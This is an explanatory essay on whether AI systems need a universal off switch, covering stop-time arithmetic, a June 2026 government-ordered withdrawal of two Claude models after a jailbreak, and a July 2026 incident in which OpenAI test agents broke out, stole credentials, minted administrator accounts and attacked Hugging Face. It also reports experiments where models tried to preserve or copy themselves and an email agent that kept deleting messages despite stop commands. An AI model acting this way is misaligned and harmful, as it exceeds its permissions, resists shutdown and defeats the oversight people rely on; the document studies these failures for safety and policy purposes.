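# Whether AI systems need a universal off switch

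## What an off switch for AI is, and what "universal" could mean

An off switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any means of halting it on command. A robot may have a physical button. More often the switch is a series of technical steps, such as stopping a company's servers from answering, cancelling the passwords a program uses, or sending out an update that disables a feature. Refineries and chemical plants already have emergency shutdown systems. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the AI version as the same idea, a way to quickly halt whatever people believe is feeding a harmful event.

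Large AI systems have no single off switch, although the term newspapers and lawmakers usually use, "kill switch", suggests one. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, companies can turn off individual servers, but the most powerful systems run across many computers and can't be shut off from a single point.

The question became urgent in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that a government order had forced the AI company to withdraw two of its Claude models from all customers. On 21 July, its competitor OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US Congress.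 Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), gave both events as reasons for the bill and cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability.

### Models, copies and agents

A *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs and that developers create largely by training it on data. A phone keyboard, for example, uses a small model to suggest the next word. Training produces a very long list of numbers called the model's *weights*. These are stored in files that can be copied, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called *inference*, which is what a computer in a data centre does when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe. Stopping inference leaves the weights intact, so the model can be started again later, and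 deleting one copy of the weights does not affect copies elsewhere.

Companies usually build a model into an *AI system*, which adds other parts, such as an app to type into or a filter that blocks certain answers. The operator can therefore intervene in several places. For instance, cutting one app's connection to a model ends the service for that app's users but leaves the model available to everyone else.

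Who can stop a model depends largely on where its copies are. A *hosted model* runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and people reach it over a network, as they do when they open ChatGPT in a browser. Other AI software runs on *managed devices*, which are phones, computers, vehicles or other machines whose software a vendor can still update remotely. The vendor can change what such a device does, but only once the device connects and accepts the update. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A student can put a small one on a laptop and use it offline for years, whatever the developer later decides.

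An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or machines instead of only answering. For example, a chatbot might list the trains to Leeds, while an agent could also buy the ticket with the user's saved card. To do this it needs *credentials*, the passwords, keys or tokens that let it use another company's system. An agent can run on either a hosted model or an open-weight one, and its use of other companies' systems adds more possible off switches. If an agent misuses a bank account, the model's host can stop the model and the bank can cancel the credential, but neither controls the other's switch.

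### What counts as turning a system off

The most widely endorsed definition of an off switch comes from *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), which calls it "a mechanism that allows for the effective shutdown of a system". The document came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries met to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Because the shutdown must be "effective", a command that reliably halts one copy of a harmful program but leaves nine others running is not an off switch for that program.

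Tegmark and colleagues also name several difficulties. AI systems are often distributed, so a shutdown has to reach parts that run in different places. Some systems do work that can't safely stop at once. Engineers call the condition in which a stopped system does the least harm a *safe state*. Cutting the power to software that is driving a car at motorway speed would not put the car in a safe state, so another system has to take over and bring it to rest. Tegmark and colleagues treat the engineering problem of building reliable mechanisms and integrating them into real products as the key challenge.

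An AI system might also act to prevent its own shutdown, a difficulty with no close counterpart in older machinery. A train resists its brakes only through momentum, but a capable AI agent may have access to the computers that hold its stop mechanism, and a system that pursues a goal has a reason to keep running until it reaches that goal. Researchers use the word *corrigibility* for the property of letting an authorised person change a system's goals or shut it down, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it in theory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances, models have attempted to preserve themselves and to copy themselves out of the computers that held them. These experiments show that the behaviour can occur, but they provide much less evidence about how often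 it would occur in ordinary use.

The 2026 edition's companion report on agents widens the idea from shutdown to "interruptibility". Operators should be able to pause an agent, redirect it, stop it or reverse what it has done, and the agent should have no way to tamper with the controls. In practice, the controls have to sit outside the agent's own reasoning, where a change in its plans cannot affect them. Reversal matters because stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, such as sending four hundred mistaken invoices. Casper and Mindermann also want *graduated measures*, steps short of full shutdown such as slowing an agent down or isolating it.

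### The links of a stop

Even a perfect off switch does nothing until somebody uses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article from Bar-Ilan University, illustrates this with an accident at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. An escalator is about the easiest machine to stop, because the hazard is visible and anyone may press the button. The delay was due entirely to the people around it.

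Stopping an AI system involves more steps. First, someone or something has to *detect* the problem, perhaps a monitoring program, a customer, or the security team of a company under attack. Someone with authority then has to *decide* to act, unless a rule written in advance triggers the stop automatically. The system's operator, or another company, has to *deliver* the command to where it can work. The command then has to *take effect*, for example by making a server drop its current jobs or a delivery robot pull in to the kerb. Later, operation *resumes*, or someone decides to keep the system off permanently.

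Perez argues that any arrangement for stopping a technology has to settle four matters: what can technically be interrupted, who may order the stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in weighing that evidence. Only the first is technical. The other three concern the decision to stop, which the image of a button obscures. Carrying out the stop can also be difficult. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the party with technical control over a given switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. An official who wants to halt an incident therefore has to find out where it originates, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, and how to reach them. Someone then has to check that the stop worked.

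Some evidence on which links fail comes from Perez, who had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. The analysis found no stop at all in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. Where a stop had been possible but absent, what was missing depended on the type of system. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use them. For vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing. The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, because a stop that comes early enough to prevent harm rarely produces an incident report. The distinction between missing authority and missing technical means is the more useful result, because improving the technology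 will not give anyone the authority to use it.

### Stop time

The links also determine how much damage a system does before it halts. *Stop time* is the time from the start of harmful behaviour to the moment it ends:

T = detect + decide + deliver + take effect

If the system does harm at a fairly steady rate, then

harm before the stop ≈ rate of harm × T

Suppose a shop's AI customer-service agent starts refunding orders that nobody has returned, five a minute at $40 each, or $200 a minute. A monitoring program notices after 20 minutes, and staff take another 30 to decide to stop the agent. The command takes one minute to arrive, and refunds already in the queue continue for another four. The stop time is 55 minutes, and the shop loses $11,000. A switch that delivered the command instantly would save only $200, while deciding in five minutes would save $5,000.

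The rate of harm can be far from steady, for example if an agent starts more copies of itself or a fault spreads from one account to the next. If the rate begins at r and doubles every d minutes, the total harm is r × (d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1), and the last minutes of the stop time add far more harm than the first. The table applies both a steady rate and a doubling rate to the refund agent, with a doubling time of ten minutes.

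| Arrangement | Stop time | Loss at a steady rate | Loss if the rate doubles every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 55 minutes | $11,000 | about $128,000 |
| Command arrives instantly | 54 minutes | $10,800 | about $119,000 |
| Staff decide in 5 minutes | 30 minutes | $6,000 | about $20,000 |

Some harms happen all at once, so they have no rate. If an agent empties an account in a single transfer, a stop prevents the loss only if it comes before the transfer. The formula also leaves out any harm that the stop itself causes.

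The 30 minutes in the example come from a procedure at OpenAI, described by Axios. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anyone who wants the agent to continue therefore has to show that the alarm is false, and if doubt remains, the agent is paused. OpenAI says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would reduce the time spent deciding to nearly zero, but nobody would then catch a false alarm before it halted legitimate work.

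### Three meanings of "universal"

People who call for a universal off switch may want a switch on every AI system, one switch design common to all systems, or one command that stops them all. Perez notes that in 1893 the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, so that the driver could control the speed of the train. The law required broadly the same means of stopping across a whole industry, but it gave nobody a single control that would halt every train in the country. Someone can consistently favour one of these for AI and oppose another, so the three need separate answers.

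"Universal" can refer to coverage, meaning that every AI system must have an off switch. The main legal texts do not go that far. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button "or a similar procedure" for systems it classes as high-risk, and the American bill applies to the most powerful ones. A rule with no exceptions would cover the phone keyboard that suggests the next word as well as an agent with access to a power station's controls. The keyboard may need no switch beyond its settings menu. The dispute is partly about whether a universal duty would add anything for harmless systems, and partly about whether anyone could comply with it for systems that their developers no longer control.

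A universal off switch could mean one common design for all AI systems, but the variety of incidents counts against this. Feldgoise and colleagues write that if a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block the criminal's network address or withdraw access to the model. If an agent has escaped from a closed test environment without its operator noticing, stopping it may take a combination of broader measures and several organisations acting together. A mechanism built to block the criminal would do little to stop the escaped agent. A weaker proposal, that all switches meet the same requirements but can differ in design, avoids this objection. One candidate requirement, from Singapore government guidance cited by Casper and Mindermann, is that the switch should run on a layer separate from the agent, where the agent cannot tamper with it. A cloud company and a robot maker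 could both meet this requirement with entirely different hardware.

The most demanding meaning of "universal" is a single command that stops every AI system. Somebody would need the power to give that command across companies and presumably across borders, and Feldgoise and colleagues warn that the broader a shutdown is, the more collateral damage it may cause. The command would also have to reach hosted models in thousands of data centres, phones that are switched off when it goes out, and laptops with Wi-Fi disabled.

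## Turning off a model that one company hosts

Hosted models are the easiest AI systems to turn off, because their users never have a copy. On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all customers worldwide. Several customers and resellers left timed records of the withdrawal, so it is an unusually good test of how shutting down a hosted model works.

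### The steps of a hosted stop

Software usually reaches a hosted model through an *application programming interface* (API), a channel that lets one program send requests to another. Each request names the model that should answer it. To stop a model, the host sets its servers to reject new requests with that name. On the night of 12 June, the software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, the model replied with a greeting. A minute later, the script received an error message with advice to switch to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model.

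Refusing new requests also ends most running sessions at the next turn, because the app normally sends a new request for each turn of a conversation. If the model is still writing an answer, the host can let it finish or cut it off. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells customers that Fable 5's safety filters can block a response partway through, and it charges them for the text produced before the block.

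The host can cut off a single customer by revoking its *API key*, the secret code that identifies it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that a few weeks before the June shutdown, the US government asked Anthropic to end one global telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly.

All of these steps take minutes once the host has decided on them. Turning the model off at resellers is harder, because some run it on their own servers. AWS offered Fable 5 in two ways (AWS, 2026). Anthropic operates one, Claude Platform on AWS, and could shut the model off there directly. The other, Amazon Bedrock, runs inside AWS's infrastructure, so Anthropic had to ask AWS to shut the model off. At 9:26 p.m. AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models "for all users in all regions",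 according to *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page on the outage-tracking site Pingoru.

Other companies had built Fable 5 into their own products. GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day. The web-hosting company Vercel did the same for its AI gateway, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models. Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether the model would return. A gateway that only passes requests along doesn't have to do anything for the stop to work. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) shows that requests to Fable 5 from customers of Netlify, another web-hosting company, were already failing when Netlify posted a notice at 4:25 the next morning.

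The last step is to send users to another model. According to Claude Marketplaces, new sessions in Anthropic's own apps switched to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8. Software that called Fable 5 through the API got only the error message, and its owner had to choose a replacement. Some suppliers chose one for their customers. Cosmic, which sells website-management software, automatically moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8, according to its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026). Other businesses first had to find every place they used the model. A law-firm guide, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, since a forgotten test system might still point to a withdrawn model.

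Rerouting also moves the workload to other models. IsDown (2026), another outage tracker, lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. The extra load from displaced users could have caused these errors, but the tracker gives no cause and lists errors on at least one Claude model almost every day that week.

### How the order came about

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations that were defending their own systems with it.

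Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

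Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials with concerns on Thursday evening and Friday morning. But Amazon had an unusual combination of roles. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, its researchers had found the problem, its chief executive reported it to the government, and its cloud business then had to carry out part of the shutdown. It's unclear whether Jassy expected his report to lead to a withdrawal.

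Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without describing it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. The letter relied on *export controls*, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The government had not previously used them against a particular AI model.

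Press accounts differ on when the 90-minute deadline was set. The Decoder reports that it came with the evening letter, in which case it would have expired around 6:50 p.m. Herrera and Nolan, like Axios, place it before the export controls, which would move the expiry to 2:30 p.m. Fable 5 was still answering requests at both times.

| Eastern time | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter | 0 |
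| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic's API refuses Willison's request | 4 h 38 min |
| 13 June, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify reports that requests are failing | 11 h 4 min |

A hosted model can therefore be stopped worldwide within hours, and the technical work probably took much less time than the table suggests. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others at the company were still talking to the government after they learned that the controls were coming, so they may have spent some of the interval deciding what to do. The status notice, copied in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), came 69 minutes before Willison's script failed. Anyone relying only on the notice would have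 thought the model was off while it was still responding. An authority that orders a stop needs to test the model itself, as Willison did.

### Why every customer lost access

The order applied to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access to the models too. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export (a *deemed export*), so the order covered a Canadian engineer in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of the person behind each request in real time, and it had no reliable way to do so.

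Checking location would not have solved the problem. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of how companies and governments can control models in use, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all offer some way to restrict where people can use a model or where it runs. But a location filter would have let in the Canadian engineer and kept out an American working in Berlin. An account name would not have been enough either, because a company may use one account for staff of twenty nationalities and for automated programs that all of them direct. Dean Ball, a former White House official quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, took the order to mean that users should expect to prove their citizenship.

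The telecommunications company was easy to cut off because Anthropic knew which customer it was. A host can quickly cut off a specific group of users if it already records what identifies them, such as an account or a billing country. If the host can't identify the group, it has to collect new information first or cut off everyone. The June shutdown is no evidence that a host could have cut off only the users described in the government's order.

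The stop also left Anthropic's other models running, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and AWS and GitHub told customers they could keep using them. Turning off one model without affecting the others is simple because every request specifies which model to use.

### Measures short of withdrawal

Withdrawing a model is the last of several measures a host can take. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, argued that developers should prepare these measures before releasing a model, because testing will miss some dangers and users will find new ways to extend what a model can do. They called the measures deployment corrections and sorted them into five groups. The table applies each group to Amazon's finding.

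| Correction | What the host does | Applied to the Fable 5 jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only approved ones | Suspend accounts that use the technique, or keep the model only for vetted security teams |
| Limits on frequency | Caps prompts, users or connected applications | Cap each account's requests, so that nobody can search thousands of programs in a day |
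| Limits on capabilities | Filters outputs, shortens the model's working memory or trains a skill out of it | Block requests that use the technique to find flaws in code |
| Limits on uses | Bans high-stakes applications or disconnects tools | Forbid testing other people's software, and disconnect tools that could run an attack |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, cuts its power, deletes it or bars its return until an independent review | Withdraw Fable 5, and Mythos 5 with it |

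Blocking users works only if the host can recognise them, and an attacker can open a new account. A cap on requests lowers the rate of harm while staff investigate, so a long stop time matters less. It would help against someone searching for flaws in bulk, but much less against someone who needs one flaw in one bank's website. To limit uses, the host has to know who the customer is and whose program it is, because a defender who asks a model to find and fix the flaws in a program may type exactly what an attacker would.

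The remaining option is to limit the model's capabilities, which Anthropic eventually did. Fable 5 already had *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new one, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. If it had existed on 12 June, Anthropic could have met the demand to fix the jailbreak without withdrawing anything, but building and checking it took about two weeks. A cruder filter would have been quicker to build, but it would have refused nearly all security work, including the help that defenders rely on.

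O'Brien and colleagues also explain why a host might choose full shutdown even if narrower measures exist. In one of their hypothetical cases, people use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a stronger hosted model, which starts giving out instructions for making dangerous pathogens. The company considers keeping the service open for trusted customers but shuts the model down completely because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It restores the model only after testing a fix. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for fast-moving failures and human decisions for cases that need careful thought.

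They expected shutdowns to become harder as more businesses came to depend on a model. Their examples of early withdrawals were Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, which lasted three days. Few products had time to become dependent on either. Fable 5 had many more users but was also only three days old when Anthropic withdrew it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be much harder.

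### Whether the stop was justified

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, gave the government's version in a post quoted by The Next Web (2026). He wrote that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, and that Amodei refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news site, the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and considered the evidence sufficient. The White House described the export controls as a last resort after hours of persuasion. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that a fix or a temporary pause would have avoided the order.

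Anthropic disputed the danger. In its statement that night, it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and already known. When it later tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could write the one exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

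Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could check them. If the results are right, the withdrawal took very little away from an attacker. The error message that Fable 5 users received that evening directed them to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws.

The government's better argument was about the safeguards more than the particular flaws. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the underlying model's hacking abilities, and a small hole in them is some evidence of larger ones. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic itself had said when it released Fable 5 that someone would probably find a *universal jailbreak*, which would unlock a wide range of hacking tasks.

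But testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 without finding one. Every model in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so if one were enough to justify a recall, almost all new releases would stop, as Anthropic complained. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected that this order didn't follow a transparent process based on technical facts. On the public evidence, the finding alone looks too weak to justify withdrawing the model from everyone. A short pause while experts examined the finding would have been easier to defend, and the two sides came close to discussing one.

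They also had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would score close to zero on added ability if Anthropic's comparisons are correct.

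Whatever the risk, the shutdown can't count as an example of an off switch ending a harm. Anthropic said at the time that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. The order may have prevented an attack, but the fact that none followed doesn't show whether it did.

### The return

It took one evening to stop the models and almost three weeks to restore them. Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks ended on the Tuesday with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic promised to restore access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud as quickly as possible after that.

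Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because it had few users and the government could approve them by name. Nationality no longer affected access to Fable 5 once the government lifted the controls. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department, particularly about access by foreigners. The new classifier addressed Amazon's jailbreak but did not check users' nationality.

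Some of the rerouting continued after the shutdown ended. Cosmic kept the agents it had moved to Opus 4.8 on that model unless customers switched them back, and recommended the older model for most work. When Vercel brought Fable 5 back, its *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* included instructions for setting up automatic fallbacks, so that a customer's software could switch models by itself next time.

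### What the providers document

Anthropic and its partners carried out the June stop within hours, but their published procedures describe something different. Ansari examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and AWS's Bedrock, using copies saved on 22 May 2026. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, reasoning that it mostly repackages OpenAI's. Ansari looked for four procedures that could serve as an off switch: slowing a customer's access after misuse, suspending a customer, retiring a model on a published timetable, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe.

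| Provider | Stopping procedures that Ansari describes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slows, then suspends, then terminates the access of customers who break its rules |
| OpenAI | Retires old models after advance notice and a transition period |
| Google Vertex AI | Retires services in the usual way, and can revoke consent-based access to designated advanced models |
| AWS Bedrock | Retires services in the usual way, with notice and help in moving to a replacement |

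Of the four companies, only Anthropic has documented escalating steps, from throttling to suspension to termination, and these deal with customers who misuse a model. The other three mainly document *deprecation*, the planned retirement of an old product, which is nearly the opposite of an emergency stop because it gives customers time to move. Ansari cites no procedure at any of the four for withdrawing a model from everybody in one evening, or for closing a whole platform.

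This is a gap in documentation more than in technology. All four providers publish limits on how many requests a customer can make and can restrict access by customer or project. AWS revoked Fable 5 on request that night, although a reader of the off-switch procedures in Ansari's survey would have expected a slow retirement with notice. Clear procedures would still help by settling in advance who decides, which customers get a warning, and how the company confirms that the model has stopped everywhere. In June, people had to work this out during the emergency.

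Ansari rates this kind of off switch as ready for use if the company running the model cooperates, but inadequate against a state that runs a model on its own servers and does not want to stop it. In June the government threatened penalties but never touched a server, and Anthropic turned off the models itself even though it believed the order was wrong.

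## Stopping an agent that acts in other systems

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, someone who used it only as a chatbot didn't get their next answer. An agent running on the same model could leave tasks unfinished, because it works through banks, mailboxes and other companies' software, which the model's host doesn't control.

Suppose a wholesaler has an agent that orders stock and pays suppliers, and the owner notices it is paying some invoices twice. By then it has sent twelve payments, scheduled thirty more for that night, and handed the job of chasing late deliveries to two other agents. It also holds a token for the accounting software that stays valid for a month. If the owner cuts the agent off from its model, it can't choose any new actions, but this won't reverse the twelve payments or stop the bank from sending the other thirty. The other two agents will also carry on, and any program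 with a copy of the token can still use it.

### The order of a complete stop

The owner should first freeze the agent, by cutting off its model, blocking its access to tools or ending its program on the computer that runs it. An agent that is still running can replace whatever the owner removes. The freeze should leave the agent's records intact, because they are the best guide to what it has started. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved while cleaning up after their own agents, which helped them connect the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

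Next, the owner asks each company that issued the agent a credential to revoke it. This also disables some jobs that nobody has found yet, because they can no longer log in. It is hard to know which credentials the agent has, because it may have picked up some that nobody gave it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems and obtained some access tokens valid for a year. An agent may also hold the key that a system uses to make credentials. Revoking credentials one by one then achieves little until someone replaces the key, because the agent can make more. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found such a key among data that earlier agents had left behind, and made itself a new administrator credential.

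SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends older remedies: short-lived credentials, accounts with only the access their task needs, and monitoring of the accounts that programs use. With a one-hour limit, the wholesaler's token would soon stop working even if everyone forgot about it.

Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't cancel work that another company has already accepted. For example, if the agent has sent a bank instructions for thirty payments to be made that night, the bank can make them without the agent logging in again, so the owner has to cancel them before the bank processes them.

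The owner also has to find the agent's *child processes* (the programs it started) and any agents it passed work to. Each may have its own credentials and may have started others. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff shut down six groups of programs that models had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and disabled 311 file stores that agents had used to exchange messages. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down everything running on that family of models. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July, ten days after it began stopping the agents.

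Last, the owner undoes as much as possible. Suppliers may refund the duplicate payments, and a backup can restore a deleted file, but if an outsider has learned a password, the owner can only replace it. After the July incident, both OpenAI and Hugging Face rebuilt affected machines, which is often safer than trying to find and reverse every change.

Restarting too early can waste this work. OpenAI took a compromised server offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

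### How long the July stop took

The agents first extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with spotting the intrusion. By then the company had removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials, but it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

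Suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own network set off an alarm at 12:03 on 19 July. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking skills and began stopping the test at 17:37, but they still hadn't connected the test to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. The source of the attack had stayed unknown for nine days after the first theft and four days after Hugging Face's public notice.

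Hugging Face could end the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. The last agent action it recovered dates from 13 July, six days before OpenAI stopped anything. But Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems, and they kept working inside OpenAI's.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced that alarm to the hacking test too, but the staff on call let the test continue. The monitoring had worked, and OpenAI could have stopped the test that day, two weeks before the theft from Hugging Face.

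The stop-time formula can be used to estimate how many actions agents take during such delays. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to the extract from its technical timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents together averaged 2.7 actions a minute. The table assumes that staff take 30 minutes to decide and that the command then works instantly. In the last column, the rate starts at the same level but doubles every six hours, as might happen if more agents keep joining.

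| Time to detect | Stop time | Actions at a steady rate | Actions if the rate doubles every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 hour | about 160 | about 170 |
| 1 day | 24.5 hours | about 4,000 | about 22,500 |

At the steady rate, an instant decision would prevent about 80 actions whether detection takes 30 minutes or a day. That is half the total in the first case but only 2% in the second, so a company that learns of a problem a day late would gain very little from a faster off switch.

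The growing rate is closer to what happened in July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an improvised message board and that 700 of these joined the attack over time. Halting any one of them would have made little difference to the attack.

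### OpenAI's new alarm rules

OpenAI has since set time limits for the first two steps of a stop. AI monitors now read models' written reasoning and their actions during tests and training, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the page, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and tools to halt every test of a given type at once.

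If the alarm had counted as severe, these limits would have required a pause by 13:03 on 19 July. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. The secrets included credentials for the security-monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, so a slow response can also put later detection at risk.

The rules might not have changed the decision on 27 June. Staff had correctly traced the alarm to an OpenAI test, and someone could call such an alarm false because a hacking test ought to produce hacking. OpenAI plans to define which behaviours staff must report upwards and who may pause a test, which should make alarms harder to dismiss for that reason. It also says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That's plausible, since the agents planned much of the attack in writing, but OpenAI made the assessment after it knew what to look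 for.

### Telling an agent to stop

A message telling an agent to stop is much weaker than cutting off its access, because the agent has to read the message and comply. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, posted about an agent she had connected to her email using OpenClaw, software for running an agent on one's own computer. She had told the agent to ask before acting. Goldman (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but with her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages without asking.

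Yue sent several commands to stop from her phone, but the agent carried on. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and stopped it by ending all its processes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports her explanation that the agent had lost her instruction to ask first during *context compaction*, when software shortens the record of a long conversation to fit the model's working memory. The evidence is Yue's own account and screenshots, and reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Still, her instruction and her commands to stop were text that the agent could lose or ignore, while ending the processes didn't depend on how the agent handled a message.

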